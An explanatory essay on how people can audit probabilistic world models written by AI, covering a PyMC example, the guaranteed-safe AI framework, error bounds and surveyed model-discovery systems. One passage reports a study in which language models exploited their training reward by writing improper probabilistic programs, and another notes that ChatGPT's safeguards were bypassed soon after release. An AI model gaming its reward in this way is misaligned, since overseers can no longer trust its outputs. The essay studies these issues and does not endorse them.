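# Human auditing of probabilistic world models built by AI

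## What there is to inspect in a probabilistic model

A probabilistic model is a mathematical account of how some data could have come about, in which chance plays a part. It relates quantities that can't be observed directly, such as a machine's true failure rate or a student's ability, to things that have been counted or measured, and attaches uncertainty to both. Statisticians have long built such models by hand, and language models now build them too. In *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models*, Li, Fox and Goodman (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 V propose models as computer code and fitted each one with standard software. They then had a language model critique the results to guide the next round of proposals.

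Some researchers want to use models like these for more than data analysis. Guaranteed-safe AI, a family of proposals in AI safety, would use a world model, a safety specification and a verifier to prove things about an AI system's behaviour. The world model is a mathematical description of how an environment behaves and how the system's actions change it. If that description is wrong, the proof doesn't establish how the system will behave in the real environment, so people who did not build the model need a way to decide whether to rely on it. Here, an audit is an examination by such people, meant to find errors and unsupported assumptions and to end in a judgement. How much they can check depends on what the builder gives them, which is easiest to see with a very small model.

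### Ten lines about an electricity network

A probabilistic program is code that states a probability model, from which software can simulate data and infer unknown quantities. The program below models the number of faults per day on an electricity network. It uses PyMC, a Python library for writing such programs, and the fourteen daily counts are fictitious.

```python
import pymc as pm

faults = [2, 0, 3, 1, 2, 4, 1, 2, 0, 3, 2, 1, 17, 2]

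with pm.Model() as network:
    rate = pm.Gamma("rate", alpha=4, beta=2)
    count = pm.Poisson("count", mu=rate, observed=faults)
    tomorrow = pm.Poisson("tomorrow", mu=rate)
    fitted = pm.sample()
    replicas = pm.sample_posterior_predictive(fitted)
```

Importing PyMC adds only the assumption that it works as documented. Even the data in the `faults` list reflect choices. Whoever wrote it used the day as the unit, gave every fault the same importance and left out the dates, so nothing later in the code can depend on the season. The `with` statement opens the model, and everything indented under it belongs to one joint probability distribution.

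The next statement defines `rate`, the average number of faults per day. The fourteen counts are evidence about this average, but no log records it. Statisticians call an unobserved quantity like this a latent variable. It needs a probability distribution before the data come in, called its prior. The author chose a gamma distribution, a family of curves over the positive numbers, with `alpha` at 4 and `beta` at 2. This gives a mean of 4/2 = 2 faults a day and a standard deviation of 1, with about 95 per cent of the probability between 0.5 and 4.4. An average of ten faults a day is nearly impossible under this prior. Less obviously, the statement also assumes that calm days and gales share the same `rate`.

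The `count` statement supplies the likelihood, the part of the model that gives the probability of the observed data for any given value of the unknowns. Under a Poisson distribution with rate *r*, the chance of exactly *k* faults in a day is

$$P(k \mid r) = \frac{r^k e^{-r}}{k!}$$

so at two faults a day, about 14 per cent of days should pass without any. There is a decent argument for this choice. A network has a great many components, each with a small chance of failing, and as *Bayesian Hierarchical Methods for Modeling Electrical Grid Component Failures* (2020) sets out, the total number of failures then comes close to a Poisson distribution. In that work, though, the rate moves with ambient conditions, and in the ten-line program it cannot.

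The Poisson form also requires the variance of the counts to equal their mean, which is not quite true of real grids. Zhou, Cruise and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian estimates of transmission line outage rates that consider line dependencies*, examined fourteen years of records from a North American utility and found that the variance of a power line's outage counts was on average 1.2 times the mean. *The impact of analytical outage modeling on expansion planning problems* (2020) models regular and severe outages as separate Poisson processes, because the outages in its data do not seem to come from a single distribution.

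The argument `observed=faults` ties the model to the data. *Probabilistic Programming with Programmable Variational Inference* (2024) describes the general mechanism. The program without its observed parts defines the prior, and the observations then raise or lower the weight of each possible value of the unknowns according to how probable that value makes them. `tomorrow` has no observed value, so PyMC will predict it. It shares `rate` with the past fortnight, which assumes that no repair programme or change of season comes in between.

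`pm.sample()` carries out the inference. Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian workflow*, write the rule behind it in one line, with θ for the unknowns and *y* for the data:

$$p(\theta \mid y) \propto p(\theta)\, p(y \mid \theta)$$

The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution over the unknowns after the data are taken into account, and it is proportional to prior times likelihood. PyMC approximates it by drawing many values, and anyone who uses the output assumes that it drew enough of them. This model's posterior can also be calculated by hand. *Gamma–Poisson Conjugacy for One Count Rate*, a tutorial on CRAN, the R language's package archive, gives the update rule, which is to add the total count to `alpha` and the number of days to `beta`. Forty faults in fourteen days turn Gamma(4, 2) into Gamma(44, 16), which has a mean of 2.75 and a standard deviation of 0.41.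 The forecast for tomorrow is therefore 2.75 faults on average. The last statement simulates new fourteen-day periods from the fitted model, for checking.

### Four things an auditor could ask for

The obvious thing to request is the program itself, in a form that a person can read. The ten lines show that the model has no place for bad weather to enter, since only `rate` feeds into `count`, even if an accompanying report claims otherwise. Checking this takes a minute, but in longer programs the time depends a good deal on how the author wrote them. Gelman and colleagues give the example of a variable named `x17` with a comment saying that it is an oxygen level and should be positive. They prefer `real<lower = 0> oxygen_level;`, where the name gives the meaning and the software enforces the bound. If the code changes and the comment doesn't, an auditor who relies on the comment may check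 the wrong thing.

Documented modelling decisions are the reasons for what a program includes and leaves out, and some of these decisions are made before anyone writes code. For example, if a single power line trips and reconnects all afternoon, someone has to decide whether that is one fault or several. The entry of 17 on day thirteen could be a storm over the whole region or one bad piece of equipment, and the code doesn't show which. Zhou and colleagues had this problem and documented how they handled it. Some power lines in their records failed once or twice in most years and then, say, ten times in one year. A common reason was that a line failed and reconnected repeatedly within a day from the same cause, so they counted each line at most once a day. They also excluded scheduled outages and interruptions of up to a minute.

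The reasons behind the Poisson line matter too. Gelman and colleagues observe that almost every analysis starts by adapting a model from a textbook, a case study or a published paper, and the gamma-Poisson pair is a very standard choice (*Estimating Rates*, a PyMC teaching notebook, applies it to goals scored in a game). The model's author may have weighed several likelihoods or just used the usual one for counts, and the code would look the same either way.

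Prior provenance is the record of whether a prior came from data, literature, an expert, or a language model and its prompt. By the update rule, the Gamma(4, 2) prior carries the same weight as two additional days with four faults between them. That is fine if the 4 and the 2 summarise last year's log, but if the author chose them by looking at the `faults` list, the same evidence is counted twice. In an extreme case, the author would set the prior to Gamma(40, 14), the totals of the data, and the posterior would be Gamma(80, 28). Its standard deviation is 0.32, whereas the fourteen days alone justify about 0.45, so the model's uncertainty would shrink by roughly 30 per cent without any new information.

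Zhou and colleagues fitted a preliminary regression to the utility's records, centred several priors on its results, and then analysed the same records. But they made most of those priors very wide (a standard deviation of 5 around a centre of 0.13, for instance), so reusing the records probably does little harm. Readers can judge this only because the paper explains how each number was derived.

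The fourth item is the revision record, an ordered list of the model versions, kept and rejected, with the reason and evidence for each change. For the fault program, this record would include whether the author tried a separate rate for stormy days and, if so, why they dropped it. The finished program doesn't contain that information, and notes justifying the program may omit it. Abandoned versions are normal. Gelman and colleagues describe an ordinary analysis as a series of models, some of them hopelessly wrong, and regard the wrong ones as unavoidable steps towards the useful ones. They recommend version control software partly because it helps analysts keep notes on findings and decisions as they work.

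A good result is also weaker evidence for a model when it is the best of many attempts. If an author tries forty versions and keeps the best, some of its advantage will come from fitting accidents of that dataset. One Stan user worried about this problem, called overfitting, in a forum thread about *AutoStan*, a system in which a coding agent revises models written in the Stan language. The user wanted the metrics for intermediate models from any fully automatic run.

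In practice the four items overlap, and a careful revision record will contain most of the reasons and much of the provenance. If a statistician kept poor records, an auditor can still ask them about the 4 and the 2. A language model will also answer, and *AutoStan* (Dürr, 2026) presents it as an advantage that users can stop the agent and ask it to explain its choices. But the answer is newly generated text that need not match whatever produced the numbers, so anything that wasn't logged at the time may be unrecoverable. There is also more to log, since in one of the paper's runs the agent went through 15 iterations on a single dataset with 500 training observations.

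### Explanation, proof and testing

People use the word "audit" loosely, and three neighbouring activities often pass for it.

One is explaining a single prediction, such as why the program expects 2.75 faults tomorrow. This can be explained exactly, because the posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean, 2, with weight 2/16, and the average of the data, 2.86, with weight 14/16. An auditor could accept this explanation and still reject the model, because 17 of the 40 faults happened on day thirteen, during a storm. Without that day the program would forecast 1.8, and it is not obvious that the storm should affect the forecast for an ordinary Wednesday.

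A proof establishes that a conclusion follows from premises. *Posterior distribution*, in The Book of Statistical Proofs, gives the theorem behind the update rule, that a gamma prior and Poisson data always yield a gamma posterior, whatever the counts represent. For *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write probabilistic programs and rewarded them for making the data probable under the program. Within the first few training steps, the models learned to exploit this reward by writing programs whose probabilities over possible data do not add up to one. The researchers then defined a restricted programming language and proved that no program in it can do this. With that proof, an auditor has one less thing to check, but still has to judge the premises, such as whether one constant rate is a sensible description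 of a power grid.

Testing a model on data comes closest to auditing, and auditors will want the results. In a posterior predictive check, the analyst compares the real data with data simulated from the fitted model. The `replicas` line is there for this check. The simulated fortnights will practically never contain a day with 17 faults, so the check exposes a misspecification, a mismatch between the model's assumptions and the process that produced the data. A likelihood that allows more spread, such as the negative binomial, would do better. The other common test is a held-out score, which measures how well the fitted model predicts data kept back from the fitting. Neither test identifies the cause of a bad result, which would look the same whether it came from a storm, a typing error or a power line that kept reconnecting.

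Tests can also only catch errors that show up in the data. If the record ended after day twelve, the counts would average 1.75 with a variance of about 1.5, close to the equal mean and variance of a Poisson distribution, and the program would pass easily. Somebody reading the code would still notice the single `rate` and ask about storms. Tests on real grids show a similar pattern. *How long is a resilience event in a transmission system?* (2022) reports a test of whether outages within an event, a group of outages close together, arrive at a constant rate. Most events are consistent with that, and the main misfits come from several outages recorded at the same moment. An engineer could have predicted these misfits from the wiring, since some faults trip several power lines at once, as Zhou and colleagues mention.

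An audit covers the test results, any proofs, and the four items above, and it must end with someone's judgment about whether the model suits a particular use. An auditor might judge the fault program good enough for rostering repair crews once day thirteen has been explained, but find that it gives no basis for deciding how many spare transformers to hold for the winter.

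## What guaranteed-safe AI asks of human auditors

The ten-line fault program doesn't include any actions, so an engineer can't use it to find out what would happen if a controller rerouted power during a storm. Guaranteed-safe AI needs models that can answer this kind of question, and the stakes are much higher than in scheduling repairs. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) brought several existing research agendas together under that name and gave them a common definition. They argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, because testers can miss dangerous inputs and because conditions change after the tests. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release.

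### A proof about a model

Take an imaginary AI system that decides how much power each line of a grid carries. The world model would give, for every state of the grid and every setting the system might choose, the probabilities of what happens next: which lines overheat, which ones trip, what the sensors read. The safety specification might require that, with some very high probability, no hospital goes without power for more than a minute. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave the choice of that probability to collective deliberation. The verifier then calculates or bounds the probability that the system meets the specification, provided that the grid behaves as the world model describes. In their notation, the world model is a function

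$$m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S))$$

It takes a state from *S* and an action from *A* and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and state. An ordinary probabilistic program would return a set containing only one distribution.

Another requirement in the definition places a heavy burden on auditors. The world model should cover every future effect of the AI system and its environment that matters to the specification. Where feasible, it should overstate the range of possible effects rather than understate it.

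Nobody has to read the proof, which may be enormous and which an AI system may well have written. Checking a proof is mechanical, even though finding one is hard. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking, so people have to understand only that code. If an untrustworthy system submits a bad proof, the checker rejects it.

The checker can't do the same for the world model, which is one of the proof's premises. Suppose the model treats line failures as independent, although storms bring down several lines at once. The verifier could then prove that the hospital keeps its power, and the checker would correctly accept the proof, but the hospital could still lose power in a storm. The checker can't detect the model's mistake because it has no access to the grid.

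People therefore don't need to worry about the proof, but they do have to trust the model, which is why Dalrymple and colleagues want it to be interpretable. They think understanding the model may be much easier than understanding the AI system directly, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a policy that plays chess well. But people invented the rules of chess and don't need to check them against anything, whereas engineers have to discover how a power grid behaves in bad weather and can get it wrong.

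*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) describes a real but limited guarantee. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to verify the onboard software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The guarantee covered bugs in the program, but not the physical process of landing or a short circuit in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so no software proof could remove the other 80 per cent. Guaranteed-safe AI would include the relevant parts of that 80 per cent in the world model, where somebody would have to check them.

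### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety each kind would provide if someone managed to build it.

| Level | What serves as the world model | What supports trust in it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing explicit; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the implementation | Nothing that anyone can check separately |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Its predictions |
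| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models | Tests of whether it gives enough credence to particular human-made models |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps built with machine learning | A full audit by human domain experts |
| 4 | Models of real-world phenomena | A formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | No assumption about the world is necessary |

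A causal model covers the effects of interventions as well as patterns in data. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) illustrates the difference with road visibility. A predictive model may capture that poor visibility goes with more collisions, but safety engineers often need to know how the risk changes when visibility itself gets worse.

At level 2, people test the generator. Suppose it is a machine-learning system that produces models of power-line failure and assigns a probability to each, and engineers already have a published model in which failures cluster in high winds. They check how much probability the system gives that model. If it gives almost none, they have found a problem. A fair share shows that the system has at least recovered something engineers knew, but the rest of the probability belongs to models that nobody has looked at. The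 test is also impossible where no one has published a model, which is where an AI-built one would be most useful.

At level 3, experts examine the models the proof depends on, including the parts with no precedent in the literature. Language models that write probabilistic programs can reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4 in this scheme, depending on how thoroughly people audit the results. Expert review could therefore move a program from level 2 to level 3 without any change to its code.

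Level 4 replaces much of that judgement with a proof that the model follows from physics. The condition, in the notation of Dalrymple and colleagues, is

$$f \mathbin{\#} a \preceq a \mathbin{\#} g$$

where *f* is the detailed dynamics, *g* the model's dynamics, *a* the relation between detailed and simplified states, and # means "followed by". In words, anything that the physics can lead to, once simplified, must be among the things that the model allows. The physics might put a cable at 71.3 degrees while the model gives only "between 60 and 80". That is fine as long as the model never excludes a temperature that the cable could reach.

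Even this leaves work for people. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that physical law alone doesn't determine whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on facts about human cells. It also doesn't determine which insulators on a grid have cracks. Somebody has to infer such starting conditions from data, using priors and likelihoods that can be wrong in all the usual ways.

People also disagree about whether the derivation from physics is possible at all. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the framework, argues in the comments under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that known physics already covers everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineering disciplines have formal models grounded in it. Another commenter replies that engineers' approximations are local to each application and rely on measurements made at the higher level. On this view, someone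 who knew only quantum field theory could not predict the details of how water freezes under pressure. Both can be right, in which case a level 4 model of a grid would still contain measured constants for an auditor to trace.

Dalrymple and colleagues put hand-built models at level 4 or 5, and their examples include aircraft controllers and epidemic simulators. This seems generous by their own definitions, since nobody has derived an epidemic simulator from physical law. Level 3 seems a better fit for the simulator, and only after experts have audited it. They also allow one system to mix levels, for instance with strong models of its sensors and weaker ones of its social surroundings, so an auditor would need to know which parts are at which level.

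### How often the model may be wrong

A world model doesn't have to be perfect for a guarantee to be worth something. Suppose that it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and that the verifier has proved that the system meets the specification for *n* steps in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues then give a lower limit on the probability that the system does so in the real world:

$$P(\text{specification met for } n \text{ steps}) \ge (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

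Each step has a chance of at least 1 − ε of going as modelled, so the proof still applies after *n* steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a grid controller that acts once a minute, the limit works out as follows.

| Chance of a model error per step | Over a day (1,440 steps) | Over a year (525,600 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 86.6% | practically 0 |
| 1 in a million | 99.86% | 59.1% |
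| 1 in 100 million | 99.999% | 99.5% |

An error rate of one in ten thousand steps is too high to support useful assurance over a year. For 99 per cent assurance over that period, the per-step error rate ε has to be below about 2 in 100 million.

One way to get better figures is to deploy the system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier clears it again. With errors at one in a million, each daily clearance carries a 99.86 per cent guarantee, but over 365 clearances the combined guarantee falls to 59 per cent. Shorter periods reduce the risk over the year only if people or monitoring software find the model's errors between clearances and someone corrects them.

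Dalrymple and colleagues present the formula as a very simple example. The ε has to be the chance of an error given that the model has been right so far. A model that is certain to fail exactly once in 1,000 steps, at a random moment, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of error at any particular step. Using that figure as ε would give a lower limit of 37 per cent, yet the model never gets through all 1,000 steps without an error. If auditors know only the unconditional chance of error at each step, the safe lower limit is 1 − *n*ε, which here is zero. However, the formula is also pessimistic, because it counts every model error as a violation of the specification, and many errors would be harmless.

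Finding a value for ε is harder. Models are often wrong because they leave something out, and errors of that kind don't occur at a small, steady rate. The fault program, for example, assumes a single rate, so it is wrong in every storm. If auditors think there is a 5 per cent chance that the grid model omits something this important, and that the omission would break the guarantee, no proof can raise their confidence above 95 per cent. Engineers might estimate ε from years of normal operation, but an AI controller that searches hard for good settings may take the grid into states that the old operators avoided, where nobody has compared the model with reality.

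### People inside the model

A grid has operators, customers and sometimes saboteurs, so a model of it has to include human behaviour in some form. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself amount to artificial general intelligence. They accept that in some cases there may be a fundamental trade-off between interpretability and accuracy.

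They would get round this with nondeterminism, which in computer science is different from randomness. The model lists the behaviours a person might show without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier has to prove that the specification holds for every one. This is why their world model returns a set of distributions.

Suppose the controller asks a night operator to approve cutting power to a factory. The operator might approve, refuse or fall asleep, and the specification holds with probability 0.9999, 0.9995 or 0.97 respectively. A probabilistic model would also need the probability of each response. If these are 90, 7 and 3 per cent, the specification holds with an overall probability of about 0.999, and an auditor should ask where the percentages came from. A nondeterministic model doesn't need them. Its guarantee is the worst of the three cases, 0.97, and the auditor should ask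 whether the list of responses is complete. For example, the operator might also approve the wrong request or switch off the alarm.

Listing fewer human actions in a world model makes the model easier to read but weakens the guarantee. If the list includes everything a person could physically do, including sabotage, there may be no controller that passes verification. Whoever builds the model then has a reason to shorten the list, and an auditor most needs to see the actions they removed.

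Nora Ammann, another co-author of the framework, defends the general idea in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), arguing that a model needs to be accurate but not exact. For example, a model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees can be entirely correct without giving the temperature. The UK's Safeguarded AI programme is funding a modelling language that can express this kind of uncertainty. Ammann thinks the approach suits areas with solid science and little chaotic behaviour, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She thinks it suits problems that depend on what individual people do much less well, unless something like the law of large numbers smooths them out, and she doesn't expect it to produce safe chatbots.

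A commenter on her post asked how anyone would construct a sound approximation of human psychology. Another suggested assuming that no message shorter than some number of bits can manipulate people, but admitted that nobody knows the number. An auditor could read that assumption quickly but would have no way to judge whether it is true.

### Is the world too complicated?

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough. They answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model yields a weak guarantee instead of a false one. This is true if the model's builders state the uncertainty honestly, but the guarantee may be too weak to use. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the group drafted the paper, expects it to be. In the comments on Ammann's post, he calls it "risible" to claim that useful approximations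 of this sort are feasible.

They also argue that an AI system capable of serious harm would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so the world must be predictable enough to model. This is less convincing, because it shows at most that a good predictive model can exist somewhere, possibly inside the AI system, and not that people could read it. An attacker also needs to predict only how its own plan will go, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything relevant that could go wrong.

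Their remaining reply, and the best one for auditing, is that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. Explicit assumptions may still be bad, but people can dispute them. In other safety-critical industries, developers must state the assumptions behind their risk estimates, and regulators can challenge them.

Dickson considers whether a verifier could establish that a new virus is harmless to people, and thinks that a precise prediction would require simulating the whole human body over years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately minimal cell, and a body has some 36 trillion cells. Ammann replies that ruling out infection doesn't require predicting the course of an illness. It would be enough to compare every protein that the virus encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells,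 and to show that no pair lets the virus in. This would also reject some useful gene therapies, which she accepts. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that biological modelling of this sort is far beyond the state of the art, and that about 40 per cent of human RNA is unknown.

Even if someone completed Ammann's comparison, an auditor would have to ask whether entering cells is the only way a sequence can do harm. Dickson mentions that someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a sequence directly into human DNA. A valid proof about surface proteins would not rule out that kind of harm.

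Omohundro's proposal is narrower. A biosafety board lists the permitted DNA sequences, and the proof establishes only that a synthesis machine can't make anything else. This is much more achievable, but it leaves the whole biological judgement to the board, without help from the proof. Dickson would add that somebody must still establish that the machine in the laboratory matches the one in the proof, with no faulty parts or hidden backdoors. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware to address this.

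A software example from the comments under Dickson's essay shows how hard it is to meet the requirement to model every relevant effect. The commenter likes verified software and thinks programmers can prove that their own code does what it should. It is much harder to prove that a series of ordinary-looking requests will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server, because the programmers would first have to write down all the ways the rest of the world could be harmed. Limiting the specification to particular harms makes the task manageable, but someone then has to judge whether those are the right harms.

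Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are theoretical as well as practical. One supporting result is that even simplified forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete, which means they can take extremely long to solve, but a proposed solution is quick to check. The result therefore seems to be a problem for whoever must produce a guarantee, and much less so for the small checker. It has no bearing on whether a given world model is true.

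### What "fully audited" could mean

Level 3 requires the world model to be "fully audited by human domain experts", but Dalrymple and colleagues give no procedure for the audit. They don't say how many experts there should be, what the experts should look at, or what happens when the experts disagree.

The most literal reading is that the experts go through every line. That is reasonable for a forty-line program, although it won't reliably reveal effects that the builder left out, because no line represents them. It works less well for larger models, and level 3 also allows a distribution over models. A thousand candidate programs of forty lines each come to 40,000 lines, most of them nearly identical. Experts would probably read a sample and test the rest, which would be hard to distinguish from level 2.

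Another reading is that experts judge every assumption. According to Zou, safety engineers need a world model to make explicit the operating assumptions, the uncertainty, the causal dependencies and the limits within which the safety claims hold. For the grid, this might mean a range of wind speeds, the chance that two lines fail together, and how long a hospital's generator takes to start. A meteorologist, a power engineer and the hospital's technician could each judge one of these, but probably none of them reads probabilistic programs. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes a format meant to be both interpretable and machine-verifiable, in which engineers can trace hazards to the conditions behind them, and illustrates it with examples from self-driving cars. Experiments are needed to find out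 whether a format like this helps auditors find mistakes, and researchers have begun to test how well people read formal specifications.

Ammann wants AI systems to help experts write world models that ideally remain "fully human auditable", whereas level 3 requires that the audit has taken place. She also suggests that an AI assistant could search for consequences of the model that are likely to surprise the expert. This would help with omissions, since an expert who sees the simulated grid survive a hurricane undamaged will ask whether the model includes wind. The expert would still see only the surprises that the assistant selected, so an auditor should be able to run the model on other cases.

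An audit would also have to state when its conclusion stops applying. The expert who approves the grid model for winds up to 100 kilometres an hour hasn't approved it for 140. Dalrymple and colleagues want monitoring software to watch for signs that the model is inaccurate, and a trustworthy backup system to take over if it finds any. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but says it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This is a fair complaint about the word "guarantee", but it doesn't count against the design, because the proof holds only if the model is accurate, and the monitor checks part of that condition.

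None of these readings produces a value for ε. Experts can report that they found no errors, or that the model gives too low a probability to two lines failing together, and a good audit would record both. But to promise 99 per cent over a year of one-minute steps, somebody has to justify an error rate of 2 in 100 million per step, which experts can't get from reading the model.

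## What AI model builders give a reader

Several research groups have built systems that write probabilistic models or world models, and usually describe the output as interpretable. Depending on the system, a reader gets a description in English, a program of six statements, a set of equations or a large collection of small rules. In several, part of the model's behaviour comes from fitted weights or a neural network, which the text doesn't explain.

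### Formulas for a single series

The Automatic Statistician, presented in 2013 and 2014, modelled one series of numbers at a time, such as monthly counts of air passengers. Its models were Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over whole curves. The key part of a Gaussian process is its kernel, a formula for how strongly the curve's values at two points in time vary together. According to Li and colleagues, human experts defined a small language of kernels, and a search procedure combined them by addition and multiplication. For example, multiplying a periodic kernel by a linear one gives a cycle whose swings grow over the years. Every model is built from a short list of parts, so programmers can write an English phrase for each part in advance, and the 2014 version described its models in ordinary language.

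The short list makes predictions less accurate on some series. Li and colleagues reran the Automatic Statistician on six series and compared it with a spectral mixture kernel, a flexible blend of five components that isn't built from named parts. The flexible kernel had a lower prediction error on four series and the same error on a fifth. A neural network called N-BEATS also did better than the Automatic Statistician on four, but worse on air passengers and wine. On the Heart series, the network's error was 0.07 and the Automatic Statistician's was 0.21. The flexible kernel also scored 0.21, so the larger error there seems to come from using Gaussian processes at all, not from using readable ones.

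Giving a language model more base kernels to build with may improve its accuracy. Li and colleagues gave a language model the same task with four base kernels, and then with eight. Its error on beer sales fell from 0.22 to 0.07, while its error on the other five series hardly changed. The run with eight kernels also tried 24 proposals instead of six, so the extra kernels may not explain all of the improvement. Each extra kernel is one more thing that a reader has to know.

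### A program for each dataset

Li and colleagues object that systems like the Automatic Statistician restrict people to models that combine conveniently. Their system, like AutoStan, can write any program that the modelling language allows. One of its PyMC programs uses six statements to model the lengths of 27 dugongs, or sea cows. In this model, a dugong's expected length rises with age and levels off at a maximum. The maximum lies between 0 and 3, the growth rate between 0 and 1, and the theoretical age at zero length between −5 and 5. Actual lengths are normally distributed around this curve, and the spread is the fourth unknown.

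A biologist would recognise this curve as the von Bertalanffy function, a standard description of animal growth. The program also predicts well, with a held-out score of 23.4 against 22.5 for a human expert's program (higher is better), though the difference is within the noise. The system matched the experts on nine of twelve versions of four datasets, some of which contained simulated data or had their descriptions removed.

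A recognisable model isn't always the better one, though. One dataset contains 40 yearly counts of peregrine falcons in the French Jura, where the population fell at first. Given a description of the data, the system wrote a logistic growth model, with parameters for the growth rate and the largest population the area can support. That curve cannot reproduce the early decline, and the model scored −173 against the expert's −142 (higher is better). When the researchers hid the description and the labels, the system wrote a fourth-degree polynomial instead. On simulated falcon data, the system scored −179 with the description and −136 without it, close to the expert's −130. The polynomial's five coefficients have no biological meaning, and its curve has no basis in population biology outside the observed years. Someone choosing between the two models just by reading them would probably pick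 the logistic one, even though it predicts worse.

### Neural networks inside readable equations

In another experiment, Li and colleagues asked their system to improve the Lotka–Volterra equations, a classic model of predators and prey. They simulated the data from these equations with one change, raising the number of predators to the power 0.95 in the term for predator growth.

One of the resulting programs contains no neural network, and a reader can follow every line of it. It adds a limit on the prey population, a saturation effect in hunting and an extra loss term for predators. All of the system's variants predicted better than the standard equations. But the simulator had no prey limit or saturation effect. The fitted values may have shrunk some of these terms to almost nothing, which the code alone doesn't show. If they didn't, a reader could understand the program perfectly and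 still come away with a false belief about the ecology.

Two other variants started from equations that already included a small network. The prompt for one of them asked for a model that an ecology expert could interpret, and the system put the network inside the handling time, which is the time a predator spends on each catch. The network takes prey density and returns an adjustment, so a reader knows where it acts but has to plot its output to see what it does. In the other variant, which lacked that request, the system added the network's outputs directly to the growth rates of both populations, where they can make up for anything missing from the equations. Li and colleagues also fitted the ordinary parameters first and froze them before training the network, because otherwise the network can dominate the model.

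This technique is useful for anyone who wants a model they can audit, since it confines the unreadable part to one named quantity with a single input. However, the ecology expert existed only in the prompt, and no ecologist read the equations for the study, so it is unknown whether an ecologist would accept a neural network as a handling time.

### Mechanisms with hidden states

*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) applies a similar approach to systems with hidden moving parts. Its agent also chooses experiments for which its candidate equations predict different results.

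The smallest models here are formulas for the speed of a chemical reaction, given seven inputs such as temperature and acidity. After 15 measurements of a simple reaction, the agent found the correct formula. For a more complicated reaction, it found the correct formula multiplied by three unnecessary factors, with an error of 0.033, within the benchmark's pass mark of 0.05. A rival system, LLM-AutoSciLab, produced a formula for the same reaction with an error of 0.75, which included a constant of 1.49 × 10⁻⁶⁹ and the temperature raised to the power 25.8. A chemist would learn very little from that formula, even though it also fits on one line and every term is visible.

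The rival did better on a third reaction. Its product of powers had an error of 0.018, while Murphy's agent had an error of 0.115 and wrote a formula in which the reaction levels off, although the real one does not. Across all the reactions, however, the agent passed 78 per cent of the runs with 25 measurements, and the rival passed 16 per cent.

A harder task was to model blood glucose in virtual diabetes patients. The simulator tracks 13 hidden quantities per patient, but the agent's models may have at most six, with up to twelve fitted parameters. In one example, the language model responded to the third six-hour episode by adding a delay in insulin's effect and a lag in the glucose sensor. A doctor could follow this, but Murphy warns that the names of hidden quantities "do not establish physiological identifiability". Another set of hidden quantities might give the same predictions, so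 he scores the models on new meals and insulin doses, not on whether they recovered the true mechanism. The agent predicted glucose much better than simpler methods but only tied with some of them on insulin.

Its glucose forecast is also a weighted average over several candidate models, with a separate set for each patient. In one example, after two episodes, disagreement between the models accounted for 38 per cent of the predicted variance in glucose, so someone reading only the top model would have missed much of the uncertainty. After six episodes, a single model had 99.8 per cent of the weight.

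### One program or many rules

An executable world model is code that people can run to simulate an environment. In WorldCoder (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024), a language model writes one Python program that takes the current state and an action and returns the next state. If the program contradicts an observation, the language model debugs it. PoE-World (2025) instead multiplies the predictions of many small programs, each with a fitted weight. For Atari games, its developers produced these programs with more than 30 prompt-based generators, with each prompt written for a kind of game mechanic they had identified beforehand.

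In *One Life to Learn*, Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to Crafter, a survival game in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights zombies. Their version of the game describes its state with more than 100 named values. In their system, OneLife, a language model plays one episode and then writes a rule for each change it observed. The researchers present such code models as "interpretable, editable, and verifiable by humans".

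Each rule is a short Python class with a condition and an effect. The zombie rule applies when a zombie is near enough to the player to be active, and moves it one step closer horizontally, or vertically if the two are already in the same column. A reader can understand this rule in under a minute. Zombies in the game move partly at random, but the reader might conclude from the rule that they always chase the player.

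The randomness enters when the software combines rules. The probability that a quantity takes the value *v*, given state *s* and action *a*, is

$$p(v \mid s, a) \propto \prod_i \phi_i(v \mid s, a)^{\theta_i}$$

where φᵢ is the probability that rule *i* gives to *v*, and θᵢ is the rule's fitted weight. The product covers every rule that applies and makes a prediction about that quantity. The language model also writes wrong rules, and the fitting is supposed to push their weights towards zero. A printout without the weights would therefore mix rules that matter with rules that the model has effectively dropped.

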